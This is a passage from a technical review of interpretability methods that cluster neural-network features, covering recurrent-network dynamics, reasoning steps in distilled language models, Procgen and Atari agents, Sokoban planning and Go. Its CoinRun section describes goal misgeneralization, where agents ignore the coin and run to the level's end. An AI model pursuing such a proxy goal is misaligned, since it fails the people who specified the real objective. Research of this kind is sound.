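Suppose one network stores two quantities, keeping 90 per cent of the first and 50 per cent of the second at each step. A second network does the same with the storage places swapped. Swapping them back makes the matrices identical, so the distance between the two networks is 0. A third network that keeps 90 per cent of both quantities is 0.4 away from each of the other two.

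Ostrow and colleagues compared 240 recurrent networks that performed the same task. Each network received occasional pulses of +1 or −1 on three channels and had to keep reporting the latest pulse on each, which requires eight stable memory states. The networks grouped by architecture when compared by the shapes of their recorded paths. They hardly differed when compared by dynamical similarity, which was correct, since earlier work had shown that they all solve the task in the same way. Another test used three systems whose average paths were indistinguishable. One system settled into either of two resting points, one could rest anywhere along a line, and one always returned to the same point. Only dynamical similarity distinguished them, which shows that systems with similar shapes in feature space can perform different computations.

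Allowing only rotations and reflections can make equivalent networks look different. Stretching one axis of a network's memory doesn't change its behaviour if the rest of the network compensates, but a rotation can't undo the stretch, so the distance between the original and stretched networks may be greater than zero. Ostrow and colleagues note that $C$ could instead range over all invertible matrices, which include stretches. The measure would then lose some properties of a true distance.

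An agent's memory also responds to what it observes, so the same network could appear to have different dynamics in two different rooms. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *InputDSA*, add the input $u_t$ to the model:

$$x_{t+1} \approx A x_t + B u_t$$

$A$ now describes how the memory would change without input, and $B$ describes how the input changes it. An input of size 1 contributes $B$ at the next step, $AB$ one step later, then $A^2B$, and so on. The method compares these sequences between networks, and also compares $A$ and $B$ separately.

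Huang and colleagues applied it to 15 artificial flies, agents trained by reinforcement learning to find the source of a smell in turbulent air. Each agent sensed only the wind and the odour at its own position. The five best succeeded in 20 to 65 per cent of test episodes, and the five worst never succeeded. The best agents were similar to each other in how inputs affected their memory, and clearly different from the worst. The two groups did not differ significantly in how the memory changed by itself.

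The fitted $B$ could also differ partly because successful flies spend their time in similar places, in and around the plume, while a lost fly may smell nothing for most of an episode. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (Mai and Clarke, 2026) makes this worry more serious. Mai and Clarke gave simulated walking and swimming robots 100 recurrent networks whose internal connections stayed fixed, and trained only a policy that used the networks' activations. The ten best agents again had similar dynamics, while the ten worst did not.

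Reinforcement never changed these connections, so either networks that happened to suit the task scored best, or good agents fed their networks similar inputs. Each network was trained only once, so luck in training could also have affected which ones scored best. Mai and Clarke used a simpler fitting method than Huang and colleagues recommend, because the recommended one became unstable. Running all the agents' networks on one shared set of recorded inputs would separate the effect of the network from the effect of where the agent went.

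### Reasoning steps in language models

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next token. Developers now train many language models by reinforcement, for instance by rewarding a correct final answer to a mathematics problem, and these models write long chains of reasoning before answering. Training a smaller model to imitate this text, which is called distillation, takes less compute, but the smaller model does not learn directly from the reward.

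*Topology of Reasoning* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) studies distilled models, which are versions of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5 trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, which itself learned by reinforcement. The paper treats each line of an answer as a step, averages the activations of the line's tokens in a late layer, and sorts all the steps into 200 clusters with k-means. Some clusters contain multiplications, others additions, and one contains lines such as "Wait, no." Each answer then becomes a path from cluster to cluster, which the paper analyses as a graph.

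The distilled models returned to an earlier cluster about five times per answer, much more often than the original Qwen models. Their graphs also had a larger diameter, which is the length of the longest of the shortest routes between any two clusters, with each link as long as the distance between the cluster centres it joins. Minegishi and colleagues connect the returns with the model rechecking its work, and the larger diameter with wider exploration.

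Both differences could have simpler causes. Reasoning models write longer answers, which have more chances to return to an earlier cluster. If each step fell into one of 200 clusters at random, about 17 per cent of 10-step answers would return to an earlier cluster, but over 99 per cent of 50-step answers would. The diameter depends on the scale of the activations, so doubling every activation would double the diameter without any extra exploration. Returns also aren't always useful. The 14-billion-parameter model returned to a cluster in every answer to a set of competition problems, partly because it kept switching between languages. The 32-billion-parameter model returned less often but got more answers right.

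It is also unclear whether these graphs reflect reinforcement or imitation. Minegishi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on 1,000 worked solutions, without any reward, increased the diameter. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) compares a base model with models trained on examples (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), by reinforcement, and by both, and finds that the two kinds of training have opposite effects. The comparison clusters sentences by a separate measure of their meaning, so it describes what the models write rather than their activations. If the opposite effects also hold for activations, the wide graphs of distilled models may result from imitation.

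In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) use the order of sentences in the clustering itself. They assume that at every sentence the model is in one of a few hidden regimes, each with its own linear rule for how the activations change. They assign each sentence to a regime using everything before and after it. Three of their four reasoning models are distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Alibaba trained the fourth, QwQ-32B, partly by reinforcement learning.

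The regimes depend on the order of the sentences. Shuffling them made the regimes much less persistent, and the model with several regimes then predicted worse than a single linear rule. Harrasse and colleagues say their most consistent finding is that reasoning models have a more differentiated transition structure than their base models, measured by how far the probabilities of the next regime are from equal.

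This measure says almost nothing about which regime follows which. Suppose there are five regimes and the model stays in its current one 80 per cent of the time. The other four share the remaining 20 per cent, so none of them can exceed an equal share, which is also 20 per cent. The measure then equals $0.8 - 1/5 = 0.6$, however the 20 per cent is divided. The published averages fit this formula closely:

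| Model, base → reasoning | Chance of staying | Effective number of regimes | Transition structure, reported | Chance of staying minus 1/regimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.70 → 0.82 | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 0.78 → 0.79 | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.40 → 0.60 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 0.78 → 0.77 | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.45 → 0.60 |
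| Qwen and QwQ, 32 billion | 0.74 → 0.79 | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.55 → 0.61 |

The consistent finding thus combines two less consistent ones. After reasoning training, the Llama and 32-billion-parameter models stay longer in a regime, while the two smaller Qwen models use more regimes. Longer answers might explain the increase in regimes, because the criterion for choosing their number tends to allow more when there is more data. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that rewarding whole answers favours persistent regimes. None of the three distilled models received such a reward, and persistence hardly changed in two of them.

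The choice of which vector to cluster matters at least as much as the choice of algorithm. In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) clustered token-by-token activations from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI trained partly by reinforcement learning. The cluster assignments switched at seemingly arbitrary places and mostly followed the words. The activations carry the history, but the current word dominates the distances between them.

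Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained a small network to compress the activations up to each token into a list of 128 numbers that predicts the next list well. K-means sorted these lists into 64 clusters, which they merged into 12 groups. The groups lasted for many tokens and matched phases such as setting up the problem, manipulating symbols and checking a result. Language models rated the similarity between descriptions based only on the groups and descriptions of the full text at 5.74 out of 10. The better of two established methods for finding interpretable features scored 4.86.

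Some of this stability comes from the training goal, since slowly changing quantities are the easiest to predict. One of these is position in the answer, which partly indicates the phase because an answer usually starts with the set-up and ends with the conclusion. It would be useful to check how well the groups match the phases among tokens at the same relative position.

*How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) summarizes the activations more drastically before applying k-means. It computes the similarities between the activations of all tokens up to a given step and keeps only the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. Reordering the tokens' vectors would not change the eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues can reflect token order only if the vectors themselves already encode it.

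Clustering can also shape how a model is trained. *SARL* (2026) clusters the steps of each answer during training and rewards the model based on the structure of the resulting graph. Orderly clusters in such a model would be much weaker evidence about how reasoning normally works, because the training selected for them.

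## Do the clusters bear on what the policy does, or only describe it?

A cluster can match a situation that people recognise and still have nothing to do with the agent's next action. For example, the features might record how far the player has got because the value estimate needs this, while the policy just runs to the right. Four kinds of evidence could connect the clusters to behaviour, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

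1. The cluster predicts the action or the return. This rules out clusters that are unrelated to behaviour. The eject button for the Atari agents relied on a link of this kind. But the cluster and the action could both depend on something else in the frame.
2. Changing the input changes the cluster and the action together. This rules out a coincidence in the recorded games, like the one between the ball and the opponent's paddle in Pong. The edit could still affect the cluster through one part of the feature and the action through another.
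3. Changing the feature, with the input left alone, changes the behaviour. The changed part of the feature must then affect the policy, though details that the cluster leaves out could matter more.
4. A policy that receives only the cluster still plays well. The cluster then holds enough information to play, provided that a policy with no information does much worse.

A policy that receives only the cluster as input is usually a new policy, so its success doesn't show that the original policy worked the same way. The same is true of the finite-state machines that replaced recurrent Atari agents.

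### The wall in Ninja and the carrot in Jumper

Zhang and colleagues show a Ninja episode in which the agent is about to jump to a lower ledge, and the frame falls into the cluster for such jumps. When a higher, safer ledge comes into view, the cluster changes to the one for jumping to a higher ledge, and the agent changes course to match. Zhang and colleagues say the clusters help us anticipate what the agent will do. One could test this claim by counting how often the agent's next jump after a frame in the higher-ledge cluster goes to a higher ledge, but they give only examples.

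In one cluster, the agent normally moves to the right edge of the level and touches the mushroom. One frame in this cluster has a wall on the right but no mushroom, and the agent paces back and forth along the ledge. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agent's approach to the mushroom depends on detecting the wall, not the mushroom. That is plausible, but the frame comes from ordinary play and may differ from the cluster's other frames in more than the missing mushroom. Erasing the wall and checking whether the agent stops pacing would be a much better test.

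In Jumper, they did edit a frame. Some frames in the clusters for touching the carrot showed no carrot, so they suspected that these clusters depended only on the compass and the distance bar. They removed the carrot from a frame in the cluster for touching a carrot below the agent, and the edited frame stayed in that cluster, which they regard as confirmation. They also warn of a self-driving car that trusts a sensor reading of an empty road while its passengers can see pedestrians crossing.

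The unchanged label says little about whether the policy ignores the carrot, for several reasons:

- The label is coarse. It changes only if the frame's position on the plane crosses into another centre's territory, and the plane keeps two numbers out of 256. The feature could move a long way without changing the label.
- The policy receives the full feature as well as the cluster number. Removing the carrot might have lowered the probability of moving down from 90 per cent to 55 per cent with no change of cluster. Zhang and colleagues don't report the action probabilities before and after the edit.
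- The compass still pointed to where the carrot had been. An agent that used both cues would have had good reason to carry on as before.
- It was one frame. If removing the carrot changed the label in 95 per cent of such frames, a single edited frame would still keep its label one time in 20. With 100 edited frames and no changes, the true rate would probably be below 3 per cent.

A better experiment would put the cues in conflict, for instance by moving the carrot to the agent's left while the compass points right, and record which way the agent goes. It would also need the reverse edit, which changes the compass and leaves the carrot in place. I suspect the agent would usually follow the compass, because the compass is always on screen and the carrot often isn't. The trained agent is available for download, so anyone can test this.

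### The coin in CoinRun

The wall in Ninja has a well-known precedent that involved no clustering. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

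At least two rules would explain this, "move right" and "move to the wall". To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the player could pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and passed through it every time, which supports "move right". The value estimate followed a different rule, since it was highest when the player was touching the wall but had not yet passed it. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to the estimate.

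This matters for the Ninja cluster because Zhang and colleagues' agents use the same features to choose actions and to estimate value. Frames with a wall on the right could cluster mainly because they used to precede a reward, and the policy might hardly use the wall. The pacing in Ninja is some evidence against this, since an agent that simply moved right wouldn't turn round, but it is a single frame from a different game.

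Agents also differ in how much they ignore an object. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained with the coin at the end of the level got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels when it was elsewhere. A program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin was often in the way. Without this comparison, 59 per cent could have been taken as evidence that the agent was fairly interested in coins. The small difference between the two might only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

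The reliance on position comes from the training levels. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of them greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. Varying the mushroom's position during training would be a good test of the Ninja cluster. If the agent then went to the mushroom, and had a cluster that followed the mushroom instead of the wall, the cluster and the behaviour would have changed together for a known reason.

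### Forcing a different action in Mountain Car

Remman and Lekkas used their Mountain Car clusters to look for faults in the policy and then tried to correct them. The goal is at the top of the right-hand hill, so a car with too little energy must first reverse up the left-hand one. The state is the car's position and velocity, and the action is how hard to accelerate in either direction. They changed the reward to −1 per step and 100 for reaching the goal, so a higher return means a faster arrival.

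They trained the policy for 100,000 steps, saved a copy every 1,000 and kept the best. The 100 starting states formed an even grid of positions and velocities. They used PaCMAP to reduce the 64 activations to 13 dimensions, because 13 directions accounted for over 99.9 per cent of the variance. PaCMAP is a relative of t-SNE that also tries to preserve the arrangement of moderately distant points. TRACLUS, which clusters stretches of path, found 42 clusters after the reduction and 17 without it.

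Remman and Lekkas prefer the 42 clusters to the 17. Several of the 17 mixed different behaviours, and one contained at least three: accelerating right while moving right, accelerating left while moving right, and accelerating left while moving left. But some of the 42 also appeared to mix behaviours, and Remman and Lekkas attribute this to poor choices by the policy, though they count mixed behaviour among the 17 against the clustering. They may be right, but deciding which is at fault requires a criterion that doesn't depend on which clustering one prefers.

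They looked most closely at states where the car has only just enough energy, or not quite enough, to go straight up. Two episodes started in a cluster that they interpreted as a push to the right to reach the goal. In one, the car soon accelerated left and rolled back. They suspected that the policy had misjudged the car's energy, so they started again from the same region and forced the first action to be a full push to the left. The return rose from 17 to 22. In a second region, where the policy switched direction early, they forced three full pushes to the right instead, and the return rose from 37 to 41.

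The agent loses one point per step, so the car arrived five steps sooner in one case and four in the other, about 6 per cent fewer steps each time. The task and the policy's actions were deterministic in these runs, so the gains aren't luck. But they come from only two starting states, and Remman and Lekkas don't report whether the same forced actions help or hurt elsewhere in those clusters.

The clusters seem to deserve little of the credit. In the first case, the cluster was interpreted as "push right to the goal", and the correction was to push left. The cluster drew attention to an episode that didn't fit its neighbours, but the correction came from knowing how a car in a valley works. Remman and Lekkas say that, in so simple a task, someone could have found the faults using domain knowledge alone.

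One could test how much the clusters helped by rerunning the episode from each of the 100 starting states twice, once with the first action forced to full left and once with it forced to full right. This would take only 200 extra episodes and would reveal every start where one such change beats the policy. If most of those starts lay in clusters that looked suspicious beforehand, the clusters would be a useful guide. They could be very useful in a task with more than two state variables, where such a search takes a lot of computation.

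Even then, forcing an action only shows that the policy chose badly. It doesn't change the feature, so it can't show that whatever the cluster represents caused the bad choice.

### Removing a cluster from the training data

Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, intervene at an earlier point. They ask which past experience led an agent to act as it does. Their agents learn offline, meaning from a fixed set of recorded games, so it's possible to take some of the recordings away and train again. The method has five steps:

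1. A separate network, trained to model sequences of play, turns each recorded stretch into one list of numbers. It does this by averaging its outputs over all the observations, actions and rewards in the stretch.
2. X-means, a version of k-means that chooses the number of clusters itself, sorts these lists.
3. A similar averaging step summarises the whole data set, and also the data set without each cluster.
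4. The original learning algorithm trains one new policy for each cluster, on all the data except that cluster.
5. For a given state, the method finds the new policies whose actions differ most from the original agent's. If several are equally different, it picks the one whose data set changed least, and attributes the original action to the missing cluster.

These clusters describe the training data as another network represents it, so they could match the agent's behaviour perfectly even if the agent's own features were organised differently. But the clustering uses the order of events much more directly than k-means on single frames does, and removing data does intervene on the policy.

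The researchers divided 717 recorded games of Seaquest into stretches of 30 steps, and 1,000 runs of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, into stretches of 25. They also used 60 paths through a small gridworld and added Breakout as an extra case. The clusters had recognisable themes, such as refilling oxygen or falling into lava. The table compares the policies by their estimated return from the start of an episode.

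| Task | Clusters | Estimate, all data | Estimates with one cluster removed | Removals that raised it | Actions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 10 | 0.306 | 0.286 to 0.306 | 0 | 2–14% |
| Seaquest | 8 | 86.0 | 3.0 to 89.2 | 2 | 90–94% |
| HalfCheetah | 10 | 131.5 | 83.6 to 138.8 | 3 | (continuous) |
| Breakout | 11 | 1.46 | 1.17 to 1.51 | 2 | 67–76% |

Deshmukh and colleagues write that the original policy matches or exceeds the others in the first three tasks, but their figures contradict this for Seaquest and HalfCheetah. These exceptions aren't necessarily a problem for the method. One of the two Seaquest clusters whose removal raised the estimate shows the submarine being destroyed, and training on fewer such failures may simply produce a higher estimate.

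The last column is more worrying, because the retrained Atari policies agreed with the original hardly more often than unrelated policies might, whichever cluster was missing. Two unrelated policies that spread their choices evenly would differ 94 per cent of the time in Seaquest, which has 18 actions, and 75 per cent of the time in Breakout, which has four. *TREX* (2026) describes this kind of method as attributing the changed behaviour to the missing trajectories. That inference is reasonable in the gridworld, where most actions stayed the same, but in the Atari games retraining may have changed the actions regardless of what was missing.

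Deshmukh and colleagues kept the starting weights and settings the same, which helps, but small differences in data can still lead two training runs to different policies. The study lacks two controls: retraining on all the data with a different random seed, and retraining after removing a random set of stretches as large as the cluster. A cluster matters only if removing it changes behaviour more than either control does.

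The evidence that the results hold across learning algorithms also probably contains a mistake. The Seaquest tables for the first and second algorithms list the same eight action-change figures, to four decimal places. Policies trained by different algorithms would not produce identical figures, so one table probably contains the other's column.

The attributions don't match the clusters' effects on estimated return either. In Seaquest, the two clusters whose removal raised the estimate received 57 per cent of the attributions, while the cluster whose removal cut it from 86 to 3 received 3 per cent. A cluster can matter for single actions without mattering for the return, but the attributions would mislead a reader who wants to know which experience made the agent perform well.

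Two teams have tried to reproduce the work and reached different conclusions. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, tested its main claims, including that training on fewer trajectories lowers the estimated return, and could only partly confirm them. Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*, rewrote the code for Seaquest and HalfCheetah and judged the method effective, but participants in their larger human study found the explanations harder to interpret in the more complex environments.

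A long stretch of play can contain several behaviours, so attributing an action to the whole stretch is imprecise. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) instead divides recorded play into segments that each show one behaviour, and attributes actions to those segments.

### Changing the feature itself

The most direct test of a cluster in the feature space would be to move a feature from one cluster to another and watch what the agent does. Nobody seems to have published this test for an ordinary Procgen or Atari agent. For the last layer of features, though, part of the result follows from arithmetic.

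Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the mean features of clusters A and B in the full feature space. Action $a$ has the score $w_a \cdot f + b_a$, so its average score in cluster A is $w_a \cdot \mu_A + b_a$. If we add $\mu_B - \mu_A$ to every feature in A, the average becomes

$$w_a \cdot (\mu_A + \mu_B - \mu_A) + b_a = w_a \cdot \mu_B + b_a,$$

which is exactly the average score in B. If the two clusters differ in their average action scores, moving the features must therefore change the scores. At this layer, the intervention adds little to the observation that the clusters predict the action scores.

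It does show how much the details inside a cluster matter. Suppose jumping leads waiting by 2 points on average in A and trails by 1 in B. The move then takes 3 points off jumping's lead in every state in A. The agent switches to waiting in a state where the lead was 2, but still jumps in a state where it was 5. If it still jumped in most states, the policy would depend more on differences within the clusters than between them.

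The agents of Zhang and colleagues allow another intervention, because the policy also receives the cluster number. The published procedure adds this number, from 0 to 7, to every entry of the feature. One could change the number and leave the rest alone. With a linear output layer, raising it by 1 changes jumping's lead over waiting by

$$S = \sum_i (w_{\text{jump},i} - w_{\text{wait},i}).$$

If $S$ is zero, the number has no effect on the choice between these two actions. If $S$ is 0.5, going from cluster 3 to 5, or from 5 to 7, adds 1 point to jumping's lead, even though the numbering is arbitrary. The number alone can't favour jumping in cluster 3 and discourage it in both 2 and 4. This makes it a clumsy way to represent eight different situations, and the policy may well have learned to rely on the feature instead.

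Calculating $S$ requires only the released agents' weights, but Zhang and colleagues report neither $S$ nor a swap of the numbers. The agent they trained without the link played about as well, but an agent trained with the link could still depend on it.

Even a strong effect would not confirm a person's description of the cluster. *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (Eaton, Balloch and colleagues, 2024) examined codebooks in agents that learn a model of their environment, in this case the survival game Crafter. The codes were inconsistent, were not guaranteed to have unique meanings, and did little to separate concepts. The design differs from that of the Procgen module, but the same doubts apply when someone names eight codes after watching clips.

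### Editing a plan in Sokoban

Changing the features is more informative when the effect has to unfold over many steps. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

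The agent's memory has three layers, each holding 32 numbers for every square of the board. The researchers trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to predict two facts about a square from its 32 numbers in a layer: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which a box will next leave it, if ever. Both facts depend on what the agent does later, so the correct answers are known only once the episode is over. The probes did far better than similar probes given the visible board instead of the memory.

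A probe has one list of 32 weights for each possible answer. To make the memory represent a given answer for a square, Bush and colleagues added that list to the square's memory:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

They designed levels with a short and a long route to the solution, where the agent normally takes the short one. At every step they added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route, until the player or box had set off along it. The intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar length. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each type.

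| Memory layer | Player's route, probe vectors | Player's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The control was necessary because random vectors also sent the player the long way about 30 per cent of the time. The rate varied greatly between sets of vectors, perhaps because any disturbance on the short route can divert the agent from it. But the probe vectors worked much more often, and the agent still solved the puzzle, which a confused agent would be unlikely to do. The plan the probes decoded from the agent's memory also changed after the intervention.

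Two further results support this. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before moving, the plan decoded by the probes became more accurate, as expected if the agent were using the time to plan. During training, the agent became able to solve extra levels when given this time as it developed a representation of the plan.

This is much stronger evidence about behaviour than any of the Procgen results, but it concerns directions that the researchers chose in advance and trained probes to find. Clustering the same memory without labels might have produced quite different groups. The experiment could be repeated with differences between cluster means in place of the probe vectors. If those also sent the agent the long way, and far more often than random vectors of the same length, that would be strong evidence that the clusters bear on what the policy does.

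### A policy that sees only the cluster

Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, went furthest in making a policy depend on clusters. He trained three agents to play Go on a 7-by-7 board, one with PPO, one with DQN and one by imitating GnuGo, an open-source Go program. He then used k-means to sort each agent's features into 64 clusters and trained a new policy to play with only the cluster number as its input. The new policy based on the PPO agent's clusters beat GnuGo in 99.1 per cent of games, compared with 98.5 per cent for the original PPO agent.

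The PPO result doesn't show that the clusters contain what a good player needs to know about the board, because the imitation agent won 98 per cent of its games without that information. All the positions it met in play fell into a single cluster, so its new policy received the same input at every move. Presumably it had a fixed order of preferred points and skipped those it couldn't legally play. A random player won only 3.5 per cent, so the opponent isn't hopeless, but a fixed routine is enough to beat it.

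In 500 positions, Pravetz also replaced the cluster number with each of five alternatives, and the chosen move changed in 69.4 per cent of cases. This result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the new policy receives almost no other information, so any such policy that treats the clusters differently will show changes. The reported p-value, about $10^{-85}$, matches a test against a change rate of 50 per cent, but the rate would be zero if the cluster number had no effect. Pravetz made the swaps in the new policy, so they can't show how the original agent chose its moves.

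Another experiment replaced the new policy's moves with random legal moves, one cluster at a time. For a cluster that covered 15 per cent of positions, the win rate fell from 100 to 51.8 per cent. For the most common cluster, which covered 33 per cent, it fell only to 90.6 per cent. Some clusters evidently contain more decisive moments than others. But the clusters depend on where k-means starts. Agreement between clusters from different starts was 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the cluster with the larger effect may not appear in another run of k-means.

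The same procedure failed in Breakout. The original PPO agent scored 15.1 points per life, and the policy that saw only which of 64 clusters each state belonged to scored 0.3, the same as random play. For DQN the score fell from 9.8 to 0.5. Pravetz explains that the right move depends on where the ball is heading, which the clusters don't record. The features must record it in some form, because the original agent chose its moves from them. K-means discarded it, presumably because the ball's movement accounts for little of the distance between features.

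The finite-state machines extracted from recurrent agents kept far more of the score in Breakout, but they had many more states and were trained further to imitate the original agents. Using more clusters, or clusters that took the previous frame into account, might also have recovered some of the lost score here.

The failure is compatible with the tunnel clusters that the Atari researchers found in the same game. The stage of the tunnel changes slowly and affects the expected return, so it can largely determine the clusters, while the choice between left and right depends on small differences between states in the same cluster. An observer could tell from the cluster that the agent is digging a tunnel without being able to predict which way the paddle will move next.
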